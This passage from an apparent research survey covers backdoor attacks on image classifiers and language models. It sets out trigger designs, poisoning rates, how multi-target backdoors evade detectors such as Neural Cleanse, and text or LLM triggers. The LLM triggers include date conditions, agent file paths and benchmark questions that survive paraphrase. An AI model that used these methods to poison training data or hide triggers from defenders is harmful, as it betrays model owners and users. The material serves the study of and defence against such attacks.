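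The M-to-N attack needs access only to the data. Hou and colleagues choose M ordinary photographs of each target class, convert them to greyscale and use them as triggers. An embedding network hides a trigger photograph inside another picture, and a second network is trained to recover it. A third network is trained to distinguish altered pictures from clean ones, which leads the embedding network to make smaller changes. The victim then trains a classifier on the poisoned images as usual.

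Hou and colleagues expected the triggers to work well because the classifier already learns the target class from similar images. With ten triggers for each of five targets, or 50 trigger-target pairs, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.88%, compared with 99.79% for one trigger per target. For a single target with ten triggers, poisoning 2% of the training set, or about 100 images per trigger on CIFAR-10, was enough for an ASR above 95%.

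Hou and colleagues found that the recovery network was essential. On CIFAR-10, an attack with four targets had an ASR of 11.1% when the embedding network was trained without the recovery network and 99.4% when it was trained with it. Without the recovery network, the embedding network learned to make the picture look clean by leaving out most of the trigger. An attack with several targets needs a hidden pattern that carries enough information to identify its target. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, reduced the ASR of M-to-N's four-target attack from 99.7% to below 50%.

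The two designs suit different attackers. Marksman can target every class, but its main version requires control over training. M-to-N requires control only over the data, but Hou and colleagues tested at most five targets. They criticise Marksman for working less well when the victim uses a different architecture. But *Marksman Backdoor* used a trained, frozen generator to poison data for new classifiers and reported ASRs of at least 99.1%, including on a different architecture.

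M-to-N and Marksman both date from 2022, a year before Schneider and colleagues claimed to be the first to study many-to-many backdoors, which can make a model assign any input to any of several classes. They also claim, more narrowly, to be the first to target every class through data poisoning. M-to-N doesn't contradict the narrower claim because it covered only some of the classes, but Marksman's test with a frozen generator nearly does.

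### When triggers interfere

An attacker can plant several existing triggers in one dataset even if they were not designed to work together. The same mix could arise without any plan if several people poison the same public data. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* tested this case by dividing the poisoned CIFAR-10 images equally among ten triggers. The table shows the ASR averaged over the ten triggers and four network architectures.

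| Images per trigger | Total poisoning rate | All triggers share one target | Each trigger shifts every class to the next | Randomly chosen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 1% | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

The triggers work well together at 500 images each, and sharing a target makes the task easier at every poisoning rate. The middle column has the worst results at low rates, but it also covers many more backdoors. Ten triggers with ten targets each make 100 trigger-target pairs, so 500 images per trigger is only about 50 per pair. This gave 88.0%, compared with 65.7% for 50 images per pair with random targets. Pairs that share a trigger therefore seem to need fewer images than pairs that each need a new one.

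The averages hide large differences between triggers. With ten images each and a shared target, a trigger computed separately for every picture reached 90.3%, while a smoothing filter reached 1.8%. Without matching tests of each trigger alone, one can't tell how much of a low score comes from competition. The paper attributes the middle column's failures at low rates to weak triggers, which fits poorly with its claim of overwriting at such low rates.

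The checkerboard patch from *BadNets* and an adversarially altered version of it do seem to have interfered with each other. With 500 images each, both had an ASR of at least 99.75% when they shared a target, but with random targets they fell to 51.6% and 41.8%. The researchers suggest that other triggers easily disturb fixed patterns. A more specific explanation is that the network confused the two patches. It could then still output the right class for both when they shared a target, but not when their targets differed.

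Overwriting is clearer when the network learns the triggers one after another. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on one trigger for ten epochs, then moved on to the next. The single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 91.9% after its own training, 41.0% after training on the checkerboard and 2.5% after training on a third trigger. An attacker who wants several backdoors to last therefore does better to plant them together, or to keep training on the old ones while adding new ones.

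Some later triggers instead restored earlier backdoors. The checkerboard's ASR had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% after training on the trigger that varies with the picture. There was also strong cross-activation between this varying trigger and a patch optimised to excite particular neurons. The patch set off the varying trigger's backdoor 93.7% of the time, and the varying trigger set off the patch's backdoor 79.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the patterns have similar pixel values. Cross-activation gives an attacker with one target a spare trigger, but it is a failure if the attacker needs the triggers to produce different answers.

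### Several triggers in a language model

The same trade-off between similarity and separation applies to text. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks robots that use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. The model sits on a central server, where the attacker can't alter it. But each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that accompanies every request and adapts the model to the robot's work. The attacker plants the backdoors in the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by controlling its training.

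Al Nahian and colleagues first learn a probability distribution over trigger words, favouring words that make the harmful plan more likely. They then sample several words, add each one to part of the training data and train the soft prompt on clean and poisoned requests together. Any one of the words should then produce the harmful plan. They tested up to 20 triggers and report that learned words work better than hand-picked ones, especially when there are many triggers. In a simulated household, one trigger produced its harmful action every time.

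The triggers all come from a distribution optimised for the same harmful plan. This resembles having several triggers share a target, which was also the easiest case for image classifiers. Al Nahian and colleagues say the triggers can also lead to different actions. Using different actions would be a harder test of how many backdoors a soft prompt can hold, because the network would have to tell the trigger words apart as well as recognise them.

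### Detectors that look for one unusual class

Extra targets can make a backdoor harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a detector published in 2019, assumes that the attacker chose one target. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign all images to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the change for the target class should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of these changes using an anomaly index and treats a value above 2 as evidence of a backdoor.

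Suppose that in the running example it takes a change of about 100 pixels to turn any picture into a cat, a dog or a truck, but only nine to turn it into an aeroplane. The aeroplane class is then a clear outlier. If the attacker plants a nine-pixel trigger for every class, the network is more dangerous, but all ten searches end with nine pixels and no class is an outlier. A defender could still look for the shortcuts by comparing these pixel counts with those from a trustworthy network trained on the same task.

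*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* suggests that the number of targets affects detection more than the number of triggers does. The detectors it tested had some success when ten triggers shared one target, but performed poorly when the triggers had many targets. Neural Cleanse also missed Marksman on all four datasets, but that result is harder to interpret because Marksman's triggers are sample-specific, which can defeat Neural Cleanse's trigger search even with one target. M-to-N stayed below the detection threshold with both one target and five, so the way it hides its triggers must explain at least part of its success.

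Schneider and colleagues used fixed patterns, which makes their attack a better test of the argument about outliers. They applied Neural Cleanse as a repair method, in which the defender retrains the network to ignore the pattern the search has found. The ASR fell from 80.1% to 70.1% with two poisoned images per class and by less than half a point with five. But three other repair methods, which do not look for an unusual class, lowered the ASR by at most 9.8 points with two images per class and one point with five, so the missing outlier can't be the only reason Neural Cleanse achieved so little. Schneider and colleagues also allowed each method to reduce clean accuracy by at most two percentage points, and gave those that need clean images only 1% of the training set. Removing the backdoors completely by further training required about 40% of the training set.

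A method that cleans the data can fail for the same reason as Neural Cleanse. SPECTRE removes suspicious training samples from only one class, so it could remove at most 0.1% of the poison in an attack spread evenly over 1,000 classes. Methods that examine one input at a time do not depend on the number of targets. One of these, STRIP, still missed 39% of the images with coded squares when Schneider and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of clean images.

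The table gives the requirements for one backdoor, several backdoors and a backdoor for every class.

| Stage | One backdoor | Several backdoors | A backdoor for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One pattern the network can recognise | Patterns it can also tell apart, unless they share a target | A rule that computes a pattern for any class, with no two classes receiving the same one |
| Poison | m samples | About K × m if the triggers are independent; less if they share parts | One or two samples per class can be enough if poison for other classes teaches the shared parts |
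| Training | Ordinary training on the poisoned data | Triggers planted together, since later ones can overwrite earlier ones | Ordinary training for shared codes; enough poison for independent triggers to take hold before early stopping; joint training for Marksman's main version |
| Evaluation | One ASR and clean accuracy | An ASR for each pair, and a test of whether triggers activate each other's backdoors | The spread over classes as well as the average, since a high average can include classes at 0% |

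## Trigger functions for images

An image trigger function takes a picture and returns an altered picture of the same size. Some designs also take a target class or random numbers as input. The output's pixel values must stay within the range of the image format, usually 0 to 255. A person should still be able to see what the picture originally showed. The network must distinguish the altered picture from the original, and the alteration must survive any resizing, compression or photographing before the picture reaches the network. Less visible triggers are often harder for the network to detect and easier for such processing to destroy.

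### Patches and blends

One formula covers both patches and blended images:

T(x) = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ t

Here t is a picture of the trigger, α is a mask with a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel and colour channel, and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for both patches and blends. For a patch, α is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the trigger replaces that part of the original image. For a blend, α is a fraction, so the original image shows through the trigger.

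Suppose a pixel of blue sky has red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200, and the trigger is white (255 in every channel). A patch changes the pixel to (255, 255, 255). With a blend ratio of 0.2, the red value becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, and the whole pixel becomes (131, 171, 211), a slightly paler blue. Each channel changes by α(t − x), where α is the blend ratio, t is the trigger's value and x is the pixel's original value, so the change is smaller when the pixel's colour is closer to the trigger's. A white square is therefore invisible on a white cloud, whether the attacker pastes it or blends it.

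A network may come to depend on both the appearance and the position of a fixed patch. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained two standard networks on CIFAR-10 with a three-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images lowered the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also lowered it sharply, but brightening them did not.

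This experiment may overstate how fragile a patch is when the attacker controls only the data. Many trainers randomly crop images during training to make the network less sensitive to position. Li, Zhai and colleagues cropped the images before adding the square, so the network always saw it in the same place. A victim who used random crops would apply them after the attacker had added the square, so the network would see it in different places.

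They also blended a similar square into the corner at a ratio of 0.2. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was again 100%, and small movements of the image also stopped this trigger from working. A blend that covers the whole image should depend less on position, since cropping removes only part of it.

### Stripes and warps

A periodic trigger adds a wave to the brightness of the picture. To make vertical stripes, the function adds Δ · sin(2πfj/w) to each pixel in column j of a picture w pixels wide, where Δ sets the strength of the stripes and f sets their number. Mauro Barni and others used such stripes as a trigger in 2019. The network can detect the spacing of the stripes anywhere in the picture, so cropping should have little effect on the trigger. But resizing changes the spacing, and smoothing or strong compression can erase narrow stripes.

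Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add nothing to the picture and instead distort it slightly. Their function works in four steps:

1. It places a coarse grid of k × k points over the picture and draws a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point.
2. It divides the shifts by their average absolute size and multiplies them by a strength s.
3. It interpolates smoothly between the grid points to get a shift M(p) for every pixel p, and limits any shift that would reach outside the picture.
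4. It gives each pixel the value found at the shifted position, T(x)(p) = x(p + M(p)), averaging neighbouring pixels where that position falls between them.

The attacker draws the warping field M once and uses it for every image. A pixel sampled halfway between neighbours with values 100 and 180 becomes 140. In an evenly coloured sky, the neighbours are equal and nothing changes, so the trigger is present only where the picture has edges or texture. Nguyen and Tran used a grid size of k = 4 and a warping strength of s = 0.5, which makes the distortion almost invisible.

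Networks trained on the warped images had a high attack success rate (ASR), but they had not learned the warp. When Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on one, it identified a few scattered points as the trigger. They concluded that the network was responding to pixel-level traces left by the warping. They added a "noise mode", in which the network is also trained on correctly labelled images with randomly disturbed versions of the warp. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had an ASR of 99.55% and classified 93.55% of images with disturbed warps correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 94.15%. The method alters about 30% of the training images, 10% with the exact warp and 20% with disturbed versions.

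Mixing a warped image with other content can break the warp. Nguyen and Tran attribute STRIP's failure to detect their attack to this, since STRIP overlays other images on the input. Photographing the images, however, rarely stopped the attack. When they displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% of the photographs still produced the target label.

### Patterns that vary

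*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen et al., 2020) varies both the trigger's pattern and its position. In its Random Backdoor attack, each poisoned image receives a new square of random pixels in one of four places. The network can't memorise one pattern, so it presumably learns to detect a patch of noise that doesn't fit the rest of the image. If there are several target classes, each has its own region of the image, so the square's position selects the target. The attack success rate was close to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of celebrity faces.

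Salem and colleagues' Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) uses a small neural network to turn random numbers into a square trigger. A conditional version, c-BaN, also takes the target class as an input, so that squares for different targets can share a position. On MNIST, BaN's squares were almost identical until the researchers added more randomness to its output. c-BaN worked with 4, 8 and 16 positions, but both attack success rate and clean accuracy fell significantly when the square could appear anywhere.

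The random squares don't depend on the picture underneath. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, made the trigger depend on it. They use the masked formula, but a generator g computes the pattern from each image. During training, 10% of the images carry their own trigger and the target label, while another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. The network therefore has to learn whether the pattern belongs to the picture. A second loss term,

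‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

grows when two different images x and x′ receive similar patterns. Without it, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The network then had to give the same triggered image both the target label and the correct one, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is what guessing would achieve.

*Input-Aware*'s patterns are easy to see. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) instead uses steganography, which hides messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a string that represents the target label, and hides the string in the image as faint noise. The attacker trains the encoder together with a decoder, which recovers the string and does the same job as the recovery network in the M-to-N attack. *GhostEncoder* (2023) uses the same mechanism to attack networks that learn from unlabelled images, but its string doesn't have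 to represent a label.

The encoder's noise differs from one image to the next but always carries the same message. A classifier may therefore learn to detect the message, much as the decoder does. The trigger is probably vulnerable to compression, as M-to-N's hidden photographs were.

### Physical objects and natural features

A physical trigger is an object in the scene, such as the Post-it note or the purple sunglasses in the 2017 experiments. The attacker can't control its exact pixels, because distance, angle and lighting change how it looks in each photograph. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried to prepare a network for this variation by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. They then printed some CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger and photographed them from near and far. They report no success rate, but for the few photographs they show, the network always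 gave the target label and a network trained with a fixed patch never did.

*WaNet*'s phone test used more images, but Nguyen and Tran warped them digitally before displaying them on the screen. The test therefore shows that the trigger still works after being photographed, but not how an attacker could apply it to a real object. Salem and colleagues' squares would be easier to apply, since an attacker can print one and attach it to the object.

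A natural feature can serve as a trigger without any change to the image. In the running example, the attacker could label every training photograph of a red ship "aeroplane" and then use any red ship to activate the backdoor. The trigger function is then a choice of scene rather than a formula for changing pixels. The network might also learn something else the red ships have in common, such as a type of harbour. Cropping and compression should do little harm to the trigger as long as the ship and its colour remain recognisable.

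A natural feature used as a trigger can activate the backdoor by accident, and the owner's own test images may include it. Nguyen and Tran avoided using ordinary changes of viewpoint as a trigger because clean photographs already vary in that way. A researcher should also test the feature on a network trained without poison, because an object such as a tennis ball can cause the wrong label even without a backdoor.

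### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) systematically tested how a patch's design affects its success. They took four networks already trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), kept most of each one fixed and retrained the rest on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. The trigger was a black, white or green square in the centre or one of the four corners, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training set and repeated each experiment five times.

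Abad and colleagues report 11,120 backdoored networks, including some with *WaNet* or encoder-based triggers. That total appears to include networks with green-square triggers on MNIST, which they say they left out because the images are grey. Without these, the design gives 9,920 networks. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on all test images, including those already in the target class, so a value of about 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 means the backdoor doesn't work.

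The attack's success often depended on the size of the square. With a black square in the bottom right corner and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, increasing the square's side from 6% to 8% of the image's side raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. In another CIFAR-10 test, the same increase raised GoogLeNet's ASR from about 10% to more than 80%. The square in the running example has a side 9.4% as long as the image's, slightly above the largest size in the study.

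The best trigger position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, squares smaller than 8% worked better in the corners than in the centre, while 8% squares worked about equally well in either. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack worked in the centre and mostly failed in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. That could explain why the centre works, but not why the corners are so poor.

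No trigger colour or position was best everywhere. Colour mattered most where it affected contrast. Black squares failed in the corners of MNIST images because the background there is already black, so the masked formula leaves the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with GoogLeNet, some small white squares worked much better than black ones. Green worked best in the centre of Tiny ImageNet images.

Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate. They varied the two by similar amounts, doubling the side of the square, which quadruples its area, and raising the poisoning rate fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%. However, they base the conclusion on plots of the success rates and don't estimate the two effects statistically. The conclusion may not hold for larger squares or for poisoning rates outside this range.

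VGG was usually the easiest network to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. AlexNet's ASR was almost zero when they retrained only its last layer, so they retrained all its fully connected layers for the main experiments. They attribute VGG's vulnerability to its larger capacity, but are unsure why AlexNet is harder to backdoor. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but it fell by about two points for ResNet on Tiny ImageNet.

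Earlier tests by Salem and colleagues also found that larger triggers were easier to learn. On MNIST, c-BaN needed a five-pixel square for a perfect ASR. A later study, *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024), found that trigger size and position mattered much less in models that produce text about images. It tested six placements and four sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels wide, and reports that the attack worked in every combination. The smallest squares may already have been large enough for the models to learn easily, but the result shows that Abad and colleagues' findings about position don't apply to every kind of image model.

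### Altered and borrowed triggers

To test how accurately an attacker has to reproduce the trigger, Li, Zhai and colleagues measured the ASR both with the original trigger and after transforming the triggered images. The table combines their results with those of Salem and colleagues, all for VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10. For the last column, Li, Zhai and colleagues shrank each image by four pixels and padded it at random, while Salem and colleagues padded the images first and then cropped them at random.

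| Trigger | Unaltered | Mirrored | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Fixed square, blended at 0.2 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Fixed patch, with random flipping and shrinking during training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random Backdoor, one target | 100% | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| c-BaN, every class a target | about 100% | 88.6% | 73.2% |

Networks trained with the trigger in several places were much more tolerant of changes in its position. In the third experiment, Li, Zhai and colleagues also transformed the clean training images, because the network might otherwise have learned to treat the black border left by shrinking as the trigger. *Lilith* (2026) argues that researchers still have a poor understanding of when a backdoor generalises to triggers outside the range covered in training.

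The results of these tests also need to include clean accuracy after the same transformation. Reducing images to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarging them again lowered the Random Backdoor's ASR to 57.4%, but clean accuracy also fell by about 15 percentage points. Strong smoothing left *Input-Aware*'s ASR at 99.67% and reduced clean accuracy to 35.24%. That ASR alone doesn't show that the trigger still worked, because the network may assign most smoothed images to the target class with or without a trigger. In the all-to-all version, where the target depends on the true class, the ASR was 35.29% and clean accuracy 34.76%, so the trigger still worked on about as many images as the network could classify correctly.

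For sample-specific triggers, researchers also need to test whether a trigger made for one image works on another, which Nguyen and Tran call the cross-trigger test. With triggers made for other images, *Input-Aware*'s network correctly labelled 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.80% of German traffic signs. Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes, since the network also misclassified about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how often another image's trigger produces the target label.

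When Nguyen and Tran trained a network without triggers borrowed from other images, its cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 10%. Almost any image's trigger worked on any other image, even though the patterns still differed. This attack would be sample-specific under the definition in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, which requires only that different images have different triggers, but not under Ma and colleagues' stricter definition.

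### Measuring how visible a trigger is

Researchers often compare the triggered image with the original using a similarity score. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. Suppose every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image is 100. Adding the white square from the running example changes nine pixels by 155 and gives a PSNR of about 25 decibels. Blending white over the whole image at 0.2 changes every pixel by 31 and gives about 18. PSNR therefore rates the square as the smaller change, although a viewer would notice it at once and might accept the paler image as normal.

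The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. It penalises uniform brightening less than pixel-by-pixel error does, but because it averages over the whole image, a small, conspicuous patch can have little effect on the score. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal features, which usually agrees better with human judgement. All three scores require the original image, which someone checking a dataset may not have. They also ignore the label, so a poisoned image of a ship can score well even though its label, "aeroplane", is visibly wrong.

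To test how visible the triggers were, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with 25 triggered versions and asked 40 participants, who knew how the attack worked, which were genuine. Participants accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine, compared with 8.7% for patches, 2.7% for stripes and 1.4% for blends. They identified the other 61.4% of the warped images, although the paper describes these images as undetectable by humans. Warped signs that were not quite round or had curved edges were among the easiest to spot, so warps may be harder to see in pictures without regular shapes.

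### Whether fainter triggers need more poison

A faint trigger changes the input only slightly, so the network may need more examples to learn it. Nguyen and Tran found that the ASR fell when they made the warp very weak. They suggest that the network then treats the poisoned samples as ordinary images with wrong labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) found a similar trade-off when hiding text in images. Longer text was easier for the network to learn but less well hidden.

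In a comparison by Abad and colleagues, patches reached an attack success rate of 99% at a poisoning rate of 2%, while encoder-based triggers reached up to 90% and warps up to 59%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, encoder-based triggers reached at most 50% and warps at most 12%. Most of each network was fixed during this training, and the fixed layers may not have picked up faint distortions. The original *WaNet* experiment trained the whole network and reached 99.55% with warps, but it also poisoned 10% of the data and used the noise mode, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of training the whole network.

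A faint trigger doesn't always need more poison. Salem and colleagues found that small squares on MNIST worked less well at blend ratios below 0.5. A trigger covering a whole CIFAR-10 image reached an ASR of 100% at a ratio of only 0.1, though this test didn't use a low poisoning rate. The attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes give a closer comparison, since each used two poisoned images per class. IU's faint optimised patterns worked nearly as well as the visible squares, while the faint tints almost always failed.

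The amount of poisoned data needed depends on how easily the network can detect the trigger, which is only partly related to how easily people can see it. An attacker may also be able to use a fainter trigger in the training data than at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that brightening the grey pixels of their trigger after training didn't reduce its attack success rate. They tested this with only one square and a high poisoning rate, so it is unclear how faint the training trigger could be.

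## Trigger functions for text and language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't shift a word slightly towards another. The blend formula for images therefore has no direct equivalent for text, and a trigger function has to insert, replace or reorder whole tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme, gives this as a reason attacks designed for images needed adapting. A small edit to text can also change its meaning. A ship with a white square in the corner of the image is still a ship, but adding the word "not" can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one.

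In early attacks on text classifiers, the target was a label, as it is for images. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes later attacks on models that write free text, with targets such as complying with harmful requests, expressing a chosen opinion or writing insecure code. If the model is an agent, which can use tools, the target may be an action. In these attacks, many different outputs can count as a success, so the target is a set S of outputs, and a triggered input counts towards the ASR if f(T(x)) belongs to S. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output belongs to S.

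### Inserted words and sentences

The simplest trigger function inserts a rare word. For example, an attacker who wants a classifier to label an unfavourable film review as favourable must write the review with that word in it or add the word to an existing review. Other people will almost never activate the backdoor by accident, but a reader may notice the word. Invisible characters avoid this problem, but text-cleaning software may remove them.

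A trigger can be a sentence made entirely of common words, which the attacker inserts into the text. The whole sentence is unlikely to occur by accident, but parts of it may, and a network that has learned to respond to a few of its words will then produce the target output when it shouldn't. One remedy is to train the network on texts that contain only part of the trigger and keep their correct label. Vu and colleagues did the same for their combined image alterations.

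The attacker can also require several words to appear together. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, states that this sharply reduces accidental activation. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs with a false trigger that still produce the target. On a Twitter dataset, an attack requiring several words had false trigger rates of 99%, 100% and 47% on three models. Attacks that inserted a single word had rates of 10 to 14%, not far above the models' ordinary error rate of about 8%. Requiring several words therefore reduces accidental activation only if the model has learned to respond only when all of them are present.

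Liu and colleagues' results do not consistently support their conclusion that phrase and sentence triggers misfire more often than single-word triggers. On an emotion dataset, one attack with a long trigger had false trigger rates of 7 to 15%, while the single-word trigger reached 62.5% with one of the models.

### Sentence structure and writing style

A trigger function can instead rewrite the whole text, usually with the help of another model. The trigger is then a structure or style, such as a particular order of clauses or the style of old poetry, and can't be detected from any individual word. The attacker still has to write or rewrite the input, but other people may activate the backdoor by accident if they use the same structure or style. The more common the pattern, the more often this happens.

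The rewriting model may also leave its own characteristic patterns in the text. The classifier could learn to recognise these instead of the intended structure, much as networks trained on *WaNet*'s images first learned to detect pixel-level traces of the warping.

### Topics, dates and other conditions

When the trigger is a topic, such as a particular politician or company, the attacker doesn't have to insert it at test time, because any user who asks about the topic activates the backdoor. Frequent questions about the topic let the attacker influence more users but also make the behaviour easier to discover.

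A date trigger works only if the user or the surrounding software states the date in the input, and many assistants receive the current date automatically. The backdoor might stay inactive until a certain year and then respond to every request that states the date. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) cites Sleeper Agents, which used the stated year as its condition, and a later attack on models that use tools. It also describes backdoors that activate only after a sequence of interactions has met several hidden conditions.

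The terms for these triggers can be confusing. *Lethe* calls attacks that depend on topic or structure "triggerless", although the topic or structure of the input still activates the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "syntactically-triggered" for attacks that depend on particular tokens, whereas other researchers use "syntactic" for sentence structure.

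A model may also learn a broader condition than the attacker intended. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this with a model trained to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The model gave such answers 17.5% of the time with the phrase used in training and 23.8% of the time with a reworded version. The paper concludes that the model had learned the meaning of the phrase. But the two phrases differ in only one verb, so the model may have been responding to the words they share. A paraphrase with entirely different words would be a better test.

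### Strings that occur without the attacker's help

Some triggers are ordinary strings that users write for their own reasons. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger is a file path in the user's request to an agent, so the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. The backdoor also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned data, and in the largest model it succeeded far more often than a backdoor triggered by an injected rare string.

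When a trigger can occur in ordinary requests, there is little difference between accidental and intended activation. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day. A phrase that occurs in one request in 100,000 would activate the backdoor 10 times a day without the attacker's help, and one that occurs in 1% of requests would activate it 10,000 times. At the higher rate, the model owner's tests might also include the trigger.

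The attacker can combine an ordinary condition with a rare one. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the trigger is a short token sequence that the attacker supplies, followed by two observations that the agent makes in its environment. The backdoor activates when all three occur in the right order. When only some of them occurred, the false trigger rate was close to zero for every model tested.

Ordinary features can also survive changes to the training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) hid triggers in multiple-choice questions that developers might reuse for training. It compared four triggers: the formatting of answer options, rare tokens, invisible characters and questions about AI. All four worked when the questions were unchanged, with an ASR of 86.4% for invisible characters and 99.2% for the AI topic. When three language models paraphrased the questions, the topic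 survived in at least 99.58% of them, and the parentheses around the options survived in every test. Paraphrasing can remove triggers that depend on exact wording.

### Measuring fluency and meaning

Early studies of text backdoors mostly reported the ASR and clean accuracy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, argued that researchers should also evaluate the triggered text. They released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that measures how much the trigger changes the text's fluency and number of grammar errors, and how similar the triggered text is to the original.

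Their measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how surprising a language model finds a text. For n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the previous ones. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens. Suppose an attacker inserts a token with a probability of one in ten million into a text with a perplexity of 100. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 178 in a text of 19 tokens but only to about 106 in a text of 200. The same trigger is therefore less conspicuous by this measure in a longer text.

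The table shows results from Cui and colleagues on SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable. They poisoned 10% of the training data for BERT, a language model. The similarity score measures how close the numerical representations of the two texts are, and is 100 for identical texts. For the last column, they trained on the same data after removing the poisoned samples.

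| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity | ASR with poison | ASR without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 | 100% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 | 100% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 | 86.1% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 | 77.3% | 29.0% |

Rare words preserved the meaning best but disrupted fluency most. Filtering out words that raise perplexity reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of rare-word triggers from 100% to 20.5%, while the ASR of the other three triggers stayed above 80%. The inserted sentence lowered perplexity because it was more predictable than the review around it, but a person might notice the change of subject.

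No trigger had the best fluency scores on every dataset. A trigger that rewrites sentence structure lowered perplexity on SST-2 but raised it by 635 on news articles, where it also added about five grammar errors per text. A fluent text may have lost its original meaning. One attack, which used a language model to write sentences around its trigger words, raised perplexity by only 5 on film reviews, but its texts scored 7.1 out of 100 for similarity to the originals.

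### Whether the trigger caused the output

A text trigger is valid if the trigger itself, and not a change in meaning, causes the new output. Cui and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a sentence of praise to an unfavourable film review. A classifier without a backdoor might now label the review favourable, perhaps correctly, so the new label would not be evidence of a backdoor. The attacker would also have failed to publish the unfavourable review they wanted.

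The last column of the table shows that a model trained without poison gave the target label to about 30% of reviews with a changed structure or style. Some of these were ordinary mistakes, since the model also misclassified about 9% of unaltered reviews. Cui and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR on a clean model, and other researchers have proposed subtracting it from the ASR on the poisoned model. After this subtraction, the poison accounts for about 88 percentage points of the ASR for rare words, 54 for sentence structure and 48 for style.

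A high similarity score between the original text and the text with the trigger does not establish that the meaning is preserved. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning, but the score may stay high because most of the words are unchanged. When the trigger is a topic, there may be no original text to compare. The researcher can instead ask the backdoored model and a model trained without poisoned data the same questions and compare their answers.

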